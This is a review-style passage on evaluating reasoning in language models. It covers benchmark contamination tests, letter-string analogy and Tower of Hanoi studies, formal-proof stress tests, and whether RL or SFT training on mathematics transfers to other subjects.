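Developers often search training data for text that overlaps with a benchmark and delete any matches. Reworded problems can escape this search. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) cites research that found such problems can still affect scores.

Outside researchers can seldom search a model's training data, so they look for signs that the model has memorized test problems. Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the exact wording of GSM8K's test problems. Models that assigned higher probabilities tended to have larger drops in score on GSM1k, but there were exceptions. The Llemma models had GSM8K problems in their training data and assigned the wording a high probability, yet their scores hardly dropped. Math-Shepherd's score dropped by 7 points,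 although it did not assign the wording an especially high probability. Its developers had trained it using a second model that judged each step of a solution, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this training conveyed the correct steps without the problems themselves.

A more direct check is to give a model the opening of a test problem and see whether it can write the rest. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used this check on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, to find out why rewards unrelated to correctness had raised the scores of Alibaba's Qwen models. One problem asks how many whole numbers *n* above 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect *n*th power. Given only the first few words, Qwen2.5-7B completed the question exactly and answered it correctly, while Llama 3.1 8B made up a different question. The table shows how often two models reproduced the missing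 part of a problem word for word.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from first 80% | Qwen, from first 60% | Llama 3.1 8B, from first 80% | Llama, from first 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 65.8% | 54.6% | 17.8% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 56.7% | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 16.7% | 0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 5.0% | 0% | 5.0% | 0% |

Qwen could complete more than half of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60 per cent of their text. Nobody could do that by guessing, so it had almost certainly seen much of MATH-500. It also answered 53.6 per cent of the problems correctly from the same partial text. But both models completed some of the new problems when they saw the first 80 per cent, presumably because many problems end in predictable ways. A tester who shows too much of the problem will therefore find contamination where there is none. The test can also miss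 contamination, because a model might have learned a solution from a reworded copy without being able to reproduce the official text.

A model that has memorised some problems may still be skilled at mathematics. Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions with up to 20 steps, which no model could have seen. Qwen solved many of the short ones but did worse as they grew longer. After training with correct rewards, it improved on these problems more than Llama did, and the researchers concluded that Qwen was probably better at mathematics.

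Testers can avoid exact copies of training problems by using problems written after a model's training data ends. But they have to know when the data ends, and the writer may have adapted an old problem. Once published, the new problems can also end up in the training data of later models. A program can keep generating new problems at random, but only of the kinds it is able to write, such as long sums.

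A private test set stays useful for longer than a public one. Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k unpublished at first, and promised to release it by June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open models reached 95 per cent. But to test models from companies such as OpenAI and Google, they had to send the problems to those companies and trust them not to train on the material. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding faulty problems. Because Apple did not release GSM-NoOp, critics of the test had to write their own irrelevant clauses and could not check how many of Apple's were ambiguous.

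### Remembered methods

A model that does equally well on GSM8K and GSM1k is not relying on stored answers, but it may still be relying on stored methods. The new problems have the same subject and form as the old ones and require the same few operations. Their writers had to keep them this similar because a lower score might otherwise only mean that the new problems were harder. A closer match makes the test better at detecting stored answers, but it also means the test measures transfer only to more similar problems. Success on GSM1k is about equally likely whether a model reasons in a general way or applies stored methods, so it is weak evidence for either.

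Ruis and colleagues looked for stored methods directly. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, using a sample of 5 million documents from the models' training data. For each document, they estimated how much the probability of a model's answer would change if that document had counted slightly more in training. They tested each model on 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions, which involved two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line between two points, or simple equations.

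For factual questions, the answer appeared in one of the 500 most influential documents for 55 per cent of the smaller model's questions and 30 per cent of the larger one's. For reasoning questions, the figures were 7.4 per cent and zero. The researchers found answers to some of the reasoning steps elsewhere in the sample, but those documents had little influence.

The influential documents tended instead to show a procedure. For each of the 20 slope questions, the larger model's 100 most influential documents included some that gave the formula for a slope or code to calculate it. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, even though the numbers differed. This pattern mostly disappeared for questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning.

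This is good evidence against the idea that models only look up answers. It fits the many-narrow-skills account well, though, because documents that helped with one type of reasoning mostly did not help with another. Singley and Anderson's theory of shared rules would predict the same, since a rule for finding slopes is of little use in simple arithmetic. However, computer code was unusually influential for all three types of problem, which hints that models may learn something from it that applies to more than one procedure.

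The researchers sampled only a small part of the training data. They acknowledge that the models might depend on rarer documents outside the sample, but think this is unlikely for such simple arithmetic. They also left out the effect of later training and tested only mathematics that the models could already do reliably, so the results may not hold for harder problems or for models later trained heavily with reinforcement learning.

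## Letter-string analogies and the Tower of Hanoi: what a failure shows

A model can give a wrong answer because it reasoned badly or because it could not meet an auxiliary demand, such as the answer format that held one model's GSM8K score to 19 per cent. Researchers have argued at length over which explanation accounts for models' failures on letter-string analogies and on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle.

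### The same analogy in two alphabets

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter introduced letter-string analogies in the 1980s as a simple way to study how people make analogies. In a typical problem, a b c d changes to a b c e, and the solver must change i j k l in the same way. Most people answer i j k m. Researchers count the usual human answer as correct, although someone could defend i j k e on the rule that the last letter always becomes e.

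Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave such problems to 57 students and to OpenAI's GPT-3 (text-davinci-003). GPT-3's odds of answering correctly were 1.76 times the students' odds, so where students got half the problems right, GPT-3 would get about 64 per cent. GPT-3 also matched or beat people on most of the other analogies in the study, and the researchers concluded that it had acquired a broad ability to solve analogies without being trained to do so.

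However, web pages discuss letter-string problems, so GPT-3 might have learned from examples. In *Response*, Hodel and West (2023) therefore shuffled the alphabet and included the new order in each question. The table shows the same analogy in both alphabets.

| Step | Ordinary alphabet | Reordered alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| First 13 letters | a b c d e f g h i j k l m | x y l k w b f z t n j r q |
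| Example | a b c d → a b c e | x y l k → x y l w |
| Find the change | The last letter, d, became the next letter, e | The last letter, k, became the next letter, w |
| New string | i j k l | t n j r |
| Make the same change | m comes after l | q comes after r |
| Answer | i j k m | t n j q |

A solver who slipped back into the ordinary alphabet would answer t n j s.

Hodel and West also made the changes larger, so that the last letter moved two places instead of one. GPT-3 then got fewer than 10 per cent right on four of the six problem types, while 121 students continued to do well. GPT-3 did about as well as before on the other two types, removing a repeated letter and sorting the string. Neither requires a letter that the string doesn't already contain.

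Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a more systematic test on 263 people and three GPT models. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols. On the simplest problems, people averaged 75 per cent correct and did about equally well on every alphabet. GPT-3 averaged 49 per cent, GPT-3.5 35 per cent and GPT-4 45 per cent, and all three did much worse on the altered alphabets, especially the symbols.

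People's advantage was much smaller on harder problems, in which the new string also differs in other ways, such as having every letter doubled or the order reversed. With three such differences, people got 26 per cent right and GPT-4 got 20 per cent.

### Failing at analogy or failing at counting

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the altered alphabets had tested counting. They argued that a solver has to convert each letter to its position in the new list, and language models are known to be bad at counting items in a list. They gave the shuffled-alphabet problems to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run short programs, which it used mainly to look up the letters' positions. This version did about as well as people, and GPT-4 without the tool did much worse. The results were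 almost the same with a second, newly shuffled alphabet, so the model had not simply memorised Hodel and West's problems.

The version with code still got 50 of 120 problems wrong. When the letters moved by one place, it solved 28 of the 30 problems that called for the next or previous letter. But it solved none of the 20 problems that involved repairing a faulty sequence. Webb and colleagues point out that 23 of the 50 wrong answers followed a valid but less abstract rule. In one problem, x k l y w becomes x y l k w. The intended rule is to sort the letters into the order of the new alphabet, but swapping the second and fourth letters gives the same result.

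Some of the improvement could have come from working step by step rather than from the ability to count. The prompt for GPT-4 without code told it to give only the answer, while the version with code usually wrote out its reasoning at length.

Lewis and Mitchell reject the counting explanation. Solving the problem in the table requires knowing only that q comes after r, not that r is the twelfth letter. They had also tested this knowledge separately by asking each model which letter comes before or after a given one in the altered alphabet. GPT-4 answered at least 97 per cent of these questions correctly, even for letters that had moved. GPT-3.5 was right only 75 per cent of the time when asked for the letter before one that had moved, so its failures are harder to interpret.

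This is good evidence that GPT-4's trouble on the simplest problems did not come from an inability to find the next letter. But solving the analogy takes several steps, and the models had to answer immediately. Lewis and Mitchell did not test prompts that let a model write out its reasoning, because the original claim concerned simple prompts. Their result shows that GPT-4 could not reliably combine the steps without writing them down, which is a narrower claim than saying it cannot reason by analogy.

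### Children, adults and unfamiliar symbols

In *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024) used shorter strings that children could manage. For example, if a b changes to a c, g h should change to g i. They gave five problems of this kind to 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four language models, then repeated them in the Greek alphabet and in an invented list of symbols. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers.

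| Group | Latin letters | Greek letters | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

Three of the four models did better than the children with Latin letters, but all four did worse with symbols. Stevenson and colleagues call the Greek problems near transfer and the symbol problems far transfer. But the symbol problems had the same purpose, format and rules as the Latin ones, so they are still fairly near transfer on Barnett and Ceci's dimensions. This makes the drop in the models' scores more striking.

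The researchers also asked the models directly for the next and previous items in each list. Llama did badly at this with symbols, so its low score on the symbol analogies is weak evidence about its ability to reason by analogy. Claude 3.5 found neighbouring items about equally well in all three lists, yet its analogy score fell from 68 to 46 per cent. The auxiliary demand of finding neighbouring items can therefore explain Llama's failure but not Claude's.

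The conditions for people and models were similar but not identical. The models saw a worked example that people did not, and they read the names of the Greek letters, such as "alpha", while people saw the letters themselves. The researchers also limited the models' answers to ten tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes. This again left no room for written reasoning, while people could think for as long as they liked.

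### Counting legs

Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*, tested several models and 194 people, most of them undergraduates, on analogies between words and symbols. In one problem, "horse" goes with four asterisks, "chicken" with two exclamation marks and "ant" with six exclamation marks. The solver must decide what goes with "human". The answer is two asterisks, because the number of symbols matches the number of legs and asterisks stand for mammals.

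GPT-4 matched about 70 per cent of the expected answers when the symbols depended only on categories such as mammal or male, but only 20 to 30 per cent when the number of symbols depended on a quantity such as how many legs an animal has. It also failed a separate test of counting characters that involved no analogy. Musker and colleagues concluded that GPT-4's trouble with the numerical problems probably came from counting, as Webb and colleagues had argued about the shuffled alphabet. Claude 3 Opus did about as well as people on all four kinds of problem in this part of the study.

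Counting does not explain the results of another part of the study, which used problems that match words to letter strings. For example, if "square" goes with C C C, "rectangle" with c c c and "circle" with C C, then "oval" goes with c c. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B did not differ significantly from people on these problems. But when the researchers changed the order of the examples, all three models did worse and people did not.

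The researchers then replaced the words with unrelated ones, such as "banana" and "fireplace", so that a solver could ignore them and complete the pattern of symbols. People's scores dropped by about 15 percentage points compared with the ordinary problems, while GPT-4's and Claude's dropped by around 50. Both models could complete the patterns when there were no words, but they did not ignore the misleading ones.

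All the models in these studies date from 2024 or earlier. *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports scores of 83 to 91 per cent on analogy questions for more recent models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B. But those questions did not use altered alphabets, so they do not show whether newer models still have this weakness.

### The Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks on the first, with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. To move *N* disks, the solver moves the top *N* − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the others back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one:

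moves for *N* disks = 2 × (moves for *N* − 1 disks) + 1 = 2ᴺ − 1.

Two disks need 3 moves, and 15 disks need 32,767.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) used the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles to test reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. They chose puzzles because they could adjust the difficulty without changing the rules. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without extended reasoning. They made 25 attempts at each puzzle size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. They also measured o3-mini's accuracy.

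The ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better on easy puzzles. The reasoning models did better at medium difficulty, but both kinds failed completely beyond a certain puzzle size. Near that size, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed a general ability to solve planning problems.

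Within days, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written mostly by the model Claude Opus, argued that the experiment had tested the wrong things. A move takes about 10 tokens to write, so listing the moves for 15 disks would take about 328,000 tokens, five times the limit. A longer list also gives a model more chances to make a mistake. The table shows how quickly both problems grow. Its last column assumes, for illustration, that a model gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time and never corrects a mistake.

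| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed for the list | Chance of a perfect list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | Almost zero |

With a constant error rate per move, accuracy would fall from 77 per cent with 8 disks to 2 per cent with 12, even if the solver understood every puzzle equally well. A sudden drop in accuracy therefore does not show that the solver's reasoning suddenly failed.

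The token limit itself explains less than Lawsen first thought. An early version of the comment assumed that models wrote the full list of moves again at every step, which would have exhausted the limit at around seven disks. Readers pointed out that models usually wrote the list only once. A 12-disk solution would then fit within the limit, but most models failed before nine disks. Lawsen then suggested that models cut their answers short to avoid excessive length, and quoted output from one model that stated this.

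That explanation does not fit all the failures. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), the models in the Apple study got the early moves right, but beyond about eight disks they broke the rules, repeated positions or produced invalid sequences. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports a new Tower of Hanoi test with a 30,000-token limit. No answer ran out of tokens, and the researchers concluded that token limits were not the main constraint.

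In the Apple study, giving models the solution procedure did not help. If a model fails when it already has the procedure, it must be failing to carry it out. Shojaee and colleagues count this as a limit on reasoning, since reasoning includes following exact steps. But a person who fully understood the procedure might also make a mistake when writing out a thousand moves, and the study did not include people for comparison.

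The river-crossing puzzle had a plainer fault. In it, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. Lawsen pointed out that the puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three. The Apple researchers had included such puzzles and marked every answer wrong, so even the correct answer, that the puzzle was impossible, would have scored zero.

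These impossible puzzles should not count, but models also failed with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves, so neither the length of the answer nor an unsolvable puzzle can explain that failure. Models could solve much longer Tower of Hanoi puzzles, which suggests that familiarity mattered, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses. This contrast is the strongest evidence in the study for the many-narrow-skills account.

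### When a failure counts

A failure counts against an ability only once the tester has controlled the auxiliary demands. A simple model shows why. Suppose a solver succeeds only if its reasoning works and it also meets every other demand, and that these are independent:

P(success) = P(reasoning works) × P(other demands met).

Suppose a general reasoner gets the reasoning right with probability 0.9, and a system with only narrow skills does so with probability 0.3. If either system meets the task's other demands 20 per cent of the time, the general reasoner fails with probability 0.82 and the narrow system with probability 0.94. The likelihood ratio is about 0.87, so a failure lowers a 50 per cent belief in general reasoning only to 47 per cent. If the tester finds that the system meets those demands 95 per cent of the time, the ratio is about 0.20, and a failure lowers the belief to 17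 per cent.

The most direct way to find that figure is to test the demand alone. Lewis and Mitchell did this with number puzzles as well as letters. Each number puzzle was a three-by-three grid with one number missing, always at the bottom right in the original version. When they moved the gap, GPT-4's score fell from 81 to 48 per cent, while people's rose from 72 to 77. GPT-4 could say where the gap was in all nine positions of a sample grid, so it had not simply misread the layout. Replacing the numbers with symbols hardly affected its score.

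A model may still meet two demands separately but fail when they are combined, as may have happened with the letter strings. Testers also have to decide in advance which demands are part of the ability, so that nobody can later blame every failure on an auxiliary demand. For example, keeping track of a thousand moves might reasonably count as part of planning, but knowing a company's token limit does not.

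Successes also need a check that no shortcut would have produced them. A gap at the bottom right comes at the end of the text, so a model can fill it by continuing the sequence, as language models are trained to do. GPT-4's original 81 per cent may partly reflect that advantage. Musker and colleagues note that researchers often dismiss models' successes as shortcuts while taking their failures at face value.

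Lawsen asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 to write a short program that solves the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, and reported very high accuracy in a small number of trials. The models didn't have to write out a long answer, but they could have reproduced the program from memory, because it is a textbook example. A variant of the puzzle with an unfamiliar rule would have been a better test.

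### Invented languages and an unfamiliar proof notation

Two studies from 2026 tried to rule out shortcuts by using unfamiliar material. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues described fictional languages to models in ordinary English and asked for text that followed their rules. The rules combined features that are rare or unknown in real languages, and the prompts gave no examples of the output, so a model that relied on common word patterns would often get the wrong answer. The researchers tested GPT-4o, OLMo, a Llama base model, and Qwen with and without extended reasoning, running each model 50 times on each rule.

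For every rule, at least one model clearly followed it, and for most rules, most models did. Some produced exact matches to difficult translations. The researchers also found that merely mentioning a feature in the prompt did not have the same effect as telling the model to use it, which makes it unlikely that the models were just echoing words from the prompt.

Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that language models can form some abstractions from the meaning of instructions. The study is good evidence against the view that models only reproduce surface patterns in text. Zimmerman and colleagues do not claim that the models are general reasoners, and their results would not support that claim, because a broad skill at following instructions would explain them equally well. Developers train most of these models extensively to follow written instructions, so only the content of the rules was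 unfamiliar.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, tested 24 models released from late 2024 onward on logical proofs. The models had to write, check or complete proofs in a stripped-down notation explained in the prompt, and a program checked the results. The researchers avoided the Tower of Hanoi and similar puzzles because a simple procedure solves them, and kept the proofs to a few pages so that length could not explain failures. The table compares the models' scores on one of the easier proof-writing tasks and on MATH-500, the set of competition-style problems.

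| Model | MATH-500 | Proof writing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 87.6% | 35% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 91.5% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 94% |

Models with almost the same score on familiar mathematics differed by up to 59 points on the proofs. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek 3.1 scored high on the mathematics but did not show equal skill at formal logic. Gemini 2.5 Pro did well at both, which is some evidence of transfer to a new notation. It is fairly near transfer, though, because textbooks and websites teach the same logic in other notations. No model succeeded on the hardest tasks in the study.

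Arkoudas and Batzoglou also separated mistakes in notation from mistakes in logic, using a program that tolerated small slips in form and looked for the first substantial error in each proof. They found that the best models often planned a proof well but carried it out unreliably. Models also often included an invalid step that they would correctly reject when shown it alone. A separate test of the rule would therefore have given these models a good score, even though they did not apply it consistently when building a proof. When the proof is short, this failure is hard to attribute to auxiliary demands.

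## Training a model on mathematics and testing it on other subjects

Thorndike and Woodworth tested people on one task, trained them on another, and then repeated the first test. Researchers can run the same kind of experiment on a language model by training several copies of it differently and testing them all on subjects that the training left out. They have tighter control than in experiments on people, because the copies start out identical and boredom and dropouts don't affect the results. The training subject is usually mathematics, because a program can check the answers and large collections of problems already exist.

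In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) first audited more than 20 open models that others had trained to reason. They used 12 benchmarks to compare each model with the one it started from. Four benchmarks covered mathematics, and four covered reasoning in science, programming, planning and medicine. The other four covered tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions or answering questions about a passage.

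### The Transferability Index

To compare models, Huan and colleagues first calculated the relative gain on each benchmark, which is the change in score divided by the starting score. They averaged these gains within each group of four and defined

Transferability Index = 100 × (average relative gain on outside benchmarks) ÷ (average relative gain in mathematics).

An index of 50 means that scores outside mathematics rose half as much, in percentage terms, as mathematics scores. A negative index means that scores outside mathematics fell while mathematics scores rose.

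Huan and colleagues give detailed results for 15 models, nine trained by SFT and six by RL. On other reasoning tasks, 14 of the 15 had a positive index. On tasks that need little reasoning, all nine SFT models had a negative index and five of the six RL models had a positive one. They concluded that most models that succeed in mathematics fail to transfer their gains, and that the training method matters most. The results support these conclusions for tasks that need little reasoning, but not for the other reasoning tasks.

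The audit also confounded the training method with the starting model. Seven of the nine SFT models started from models that already followed instructions well, whereas all six RL models started from base models. A base model often rambles or answers in the wrong form, so almost any further training can raise its scores. The scores of a model that already follows instructions have less room to rise and more room to fall.

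Huan and colleagues removed this difference by training two copies of one base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same set of about 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one copy by RL, rewarding each correct final answer, and the other by SFT, to imitate correct worked answers from a larger Qwen model. The table gives the scores in per cent.

| Benchmark | Before training | After RL | After SFT |
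|---|---|---|---|
| **Mathematics** | | | |
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 38.0 | 37.0 |
| MATH-500 | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 27.9 | 33.8 | 25.0 |
| **Other reasoning** | | | |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
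| **Little reasoning** | | | |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| HaluEval (spotting false answers) | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 |

For the RL copy, the relative gains in mathematics are 3.28, 3.09, 0.45 and 0.21, which average 1.76. On the other reasoning tasks they are 0.35, 0.37, 5.11 and 0.07, which average 1.48. The index is therefore 100 × 1.48 ÷ 1.76, or about 84, but Huan and colleagues report 79.6. They also report an average score of 60.0 for the RL copy on these four tasks, but the four scores average 51.0.

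A larger problem is that ACPBench supplies most of the gain. Without it, the RL copy's index falls from 84 to about 15, and the SFT copy's falls from about 86 to just below zero. (The printed figure for the SFT copy is 68.6, which is also its ACPBench score, so it may be a copying error.) SFT therefore appears to transfer slightly better than RL when ACPBench is included, but only RL transfers at all without it. On the tasks that need little reasoning, removing CoQA similarly lowers the RL copy's index from 29 to about 5.

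Dividing by the gain in mathematics can also produce absurd values when that gain is small. Huan and colleagues trained a second SFT copy on answers without long written reasoning, and its average mathematics score rose only from 27.7 to 32.3 per cent. Its index for other reasoning was therefore 741.5, almost nine times that of the RL copy. The plain scores are better evidence of transfer than the index. RL on mathematics alone raised the programming score by about 11 points and the science score by 15.

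### Reasoning or answering in the required form

The base model's 10.7 per cent on ACPBench is suspiciously low, because the test was multiple choice and guessing would usually score higher. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 54.3 per cent for the same base model on ACPBench under different test settings. All three of Huan and colleagues' trained copies scored between 65 and 70 per cent, including the one that had hardly improved at mathematics. If better reasoning had caused the rise, that copy should have gained less than the others. Most of the improvement was probably in giving answers in a form that the scoring program recognises.

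Answering in the wrong format can also make a model look worse than it is. HaluEval questions require a yes or no, so random guessing would score around 50 per cent. The SFT copy scored 2.3 per cent, which suggests that it mostly failed to give a plain yes or no. Huan and colleagues also had the copies write a resignation email and counted the words and word fragments that the base model would have ranked lower. The RL copy's email had 14 and the SFT copy's had 158, including many instances of "Wait" and "Maybe". The SFT copy had learned from its teacher to write out its thinking, and did so even where it did not help.

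Cheng and colleagues describe a similar failure after RL. One question required a single request to a software tool for facts about axolotls. Both the base model and the mathematics-trained copy made the request correctly, but the copy then invented the rest of the conversation and repeated itself, so the scoring program marked it wrong. Other losses were real errors of judgment. For example, the same copy accepted a false statement about which of two magazines was older, although it had been given the dates.

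The SFT copy's losses therefore don't establish that imitation destroys reasoning. The learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, was also 50 times higher for SFT than for RL. Such settings are common for the two methods, but they make it harder to tell whether the method or the amount of change caused the losses.

Testing component skills separately can show which ones improve with training and which get worse. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (Bai, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares SFT and RL versions of Qwen models on calculation, listing cases, following a process through time, recalling facts and finding errors. The RL versions had a more even profile across these skills, while the SFT versions often improved sharply at one or two and fell below their starting level at others. Both kinds transferred only weakly to tasks that need little reasoning.

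### The same training with opposite results

If mathematics trains a general ability, the same training should help different models in roughly the same way. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma 3 12B on the RL problems that Huan and colleagues had used, then tested both models on 14 benchmarks outside mathematics. On eight of the 14, one model improved and the other got worse. The table shows some of the results, with two mathematics benchmarks first.

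| Benchmark | Qwen, before and after RL | Gemma, before and after RL |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
| AIME 2024 | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 21.0 → 23.6 | 24.4 → 21.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 50.0 → 63.5 | 76.5 → 68.1 |
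| ToolUse (requests to software) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |

Qwen improved on eight of the outside benchmarks and Gemma on four. Huan and colleagues' formula gives an index of about 20 when applied to Qwen's scores on the same four outside reasoning benchmarks. That is close to the 15 their own figures give without ACPBench, although one of the four mathematics benchmarks differed.

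Qwen and Gemma differed in ways that make their results hard to compare. Qwen started as a base model, whereas Gemma had already learned to follow instructions, so Qwen had more to gain from learning to answer properly. Gemma also improved very little at mathematics, which makes it a poor test of whether such improvement transfers to other subjects. A fairer comparison would start both models at the same stage and train them until they had improved by similar amounts at mathematics. Some of the differences are also small enough to be due to chance.

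A claim that RL on mathematics improves reasoning in general needs evidence from more than one family of models. The effect of SFT also differed between the two models, lowering Gemma's scores on all 14 outside benchmarks and Qwen's on ten. The worked answers used for SFT came from a Qwen model, and Cheng and colleagues think the Qwen student was a better match for that teacher.

### Choosing among strategies

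Cheng and colleagues explain the mixed results with a simplified mathematical model. In this model, a language model answers a problem by first picking a strategy, such as algebra or checking every case, and then carrying it out. RL makes the strategies that earn rewards in training more likely. The language model also becomes more likely to use them on problems outside its training that it represents in a similar way, whether or not they work there.

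With one training problem and two strategies, A and B, the rule for an outside problem is

new odds of A = old odds of A × (factor by which training changed the odds of A)^similarity.

The similarity is 0 if the model represents the two problems in unrelated ways and 1 if it represents them alike. Suppose the model first uses A on 30 per cent of attempts at both problems, and training raises this to 90 per cent on the training problem. This multiplies the odds of using A there by 21, from 3:7 to 9:1. If the similarity is 0.5, the odds on the outside problem are multiplied by √21, or about 4.6, so the model uses A on about 66 per cent of attempts. If A is the right strategy for the outside problem, the model's success rate there can more than double, from 30 to 66 per cent, but if B is right, it falls from 70 to 34 per cent.

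In this example the model learns no new strategy, yet its score on other subjects changes a lot. This account resembles Thorndike's theory of identical elements, with strategies as the elements, and both can be made to fit any result after the fact. To predict whether the score will rise or fall, someone would have to list beforehand which strategies the training favours and which ones each task in the other subjects needs.

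To look for such a shift, Cheng and colleagues collected 16 answers from Qwen, before and after RL, to each of 240 questions in mathematics, science and programming. Another language model described the strategy in each answer and grouped similar strategies. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, with a 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop of 0.38 to 0.78. On one programming question, the base model used three strategies, and the trained copy used only one of them.

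However, 487 of the trained copy's 3,840 answers, or 12.7 per cent, used a strategy that did not appear in the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On another programming question, all 16 base answers compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the trained copy's answers used a faster search. Sixteen base answers are too few to establish that the trained copy has a new skill, because a strategy that the base model uses 5 per cent of the time has a 44 per cent chance (0.95¹⁶) of not appearing in 16 attempts.

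### A thousand attempts

Giving both versions many more attempts is a better way to find out what the base model could already do. Cheng and colleagues let each version try every problem 1,024 times and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. If RL only makes a model choose its existing methods more reliably, it should help greatly on the first attempt and much less across all 1,024. The table gives the percentage of problems that Qwen solved.

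| Benchmark | One attempt, before and after RL | 1,024 attempts, before and after RL |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 73 → 87 | 98 → 97 |
| AIME 2024 | 16 → 33 | 90 → 83 |
| AIME 2025 | 12 → 24 | 77 → 83 |
| CodeContests | 20 → 26 | 63 → 64 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 37 → 46 | 100 → 97 |
| BoxNet (a puzzle) | 4 → 10 | 34 → 51 |

On the first five benchmarks, the trained copy's first-attempt advantage shrank or reversed when both models had 1,024 attempts. The base model solved most of these problems within that many attempts, from 63 per cent on CodeContests to all of GPQA-Diamond. On BoxNet, however, the trained copy still solved many more problems over 1,024 attempts. Gemma's coverage of BoxNet also rose, from 16 to 30 per cent, although its first attempts got slightly worse.

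These figures are weak evidence. AIME has only 30 problems a year, and the drop in 2024 comes from two problems, one of which the base model had solved in three of its 1,024 attempts and the other in just one. The change in each of the two years could easily be due to chance. GPQA-Diamond is multiple choice, so random guessing will get every question right at least once in a thousand attempts. The rise on BoxNet does not prove that RL created a new strategy, because in Cheng and colleagues' mathematical model, making a very rare strategy somewhat less rare has the same effect.

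### Transfer between other subjects

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) assembled GURU, a collection of problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic, tables and simulation (predicting what a piece of code will do). They used RL to train copies of two Qwen base models, each copy on 3,000 problems from a single subject, and tested every copy on all six subjects.

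Scores in mathematics, programming and science improved after training on other subjects. Scores in logic, simulation and tables hardly improved unless the model had been trained on them directly. Even within mathematics and programming, training on other subjects raised scores less on harder tests than on easier ones. The GURU researchers suggest that the base models' pretraining included a lot of mathematics, programming and science, so almost any RL could bring out what the models had already learned. They did not measure that exposure, so this remains a hypothesis.

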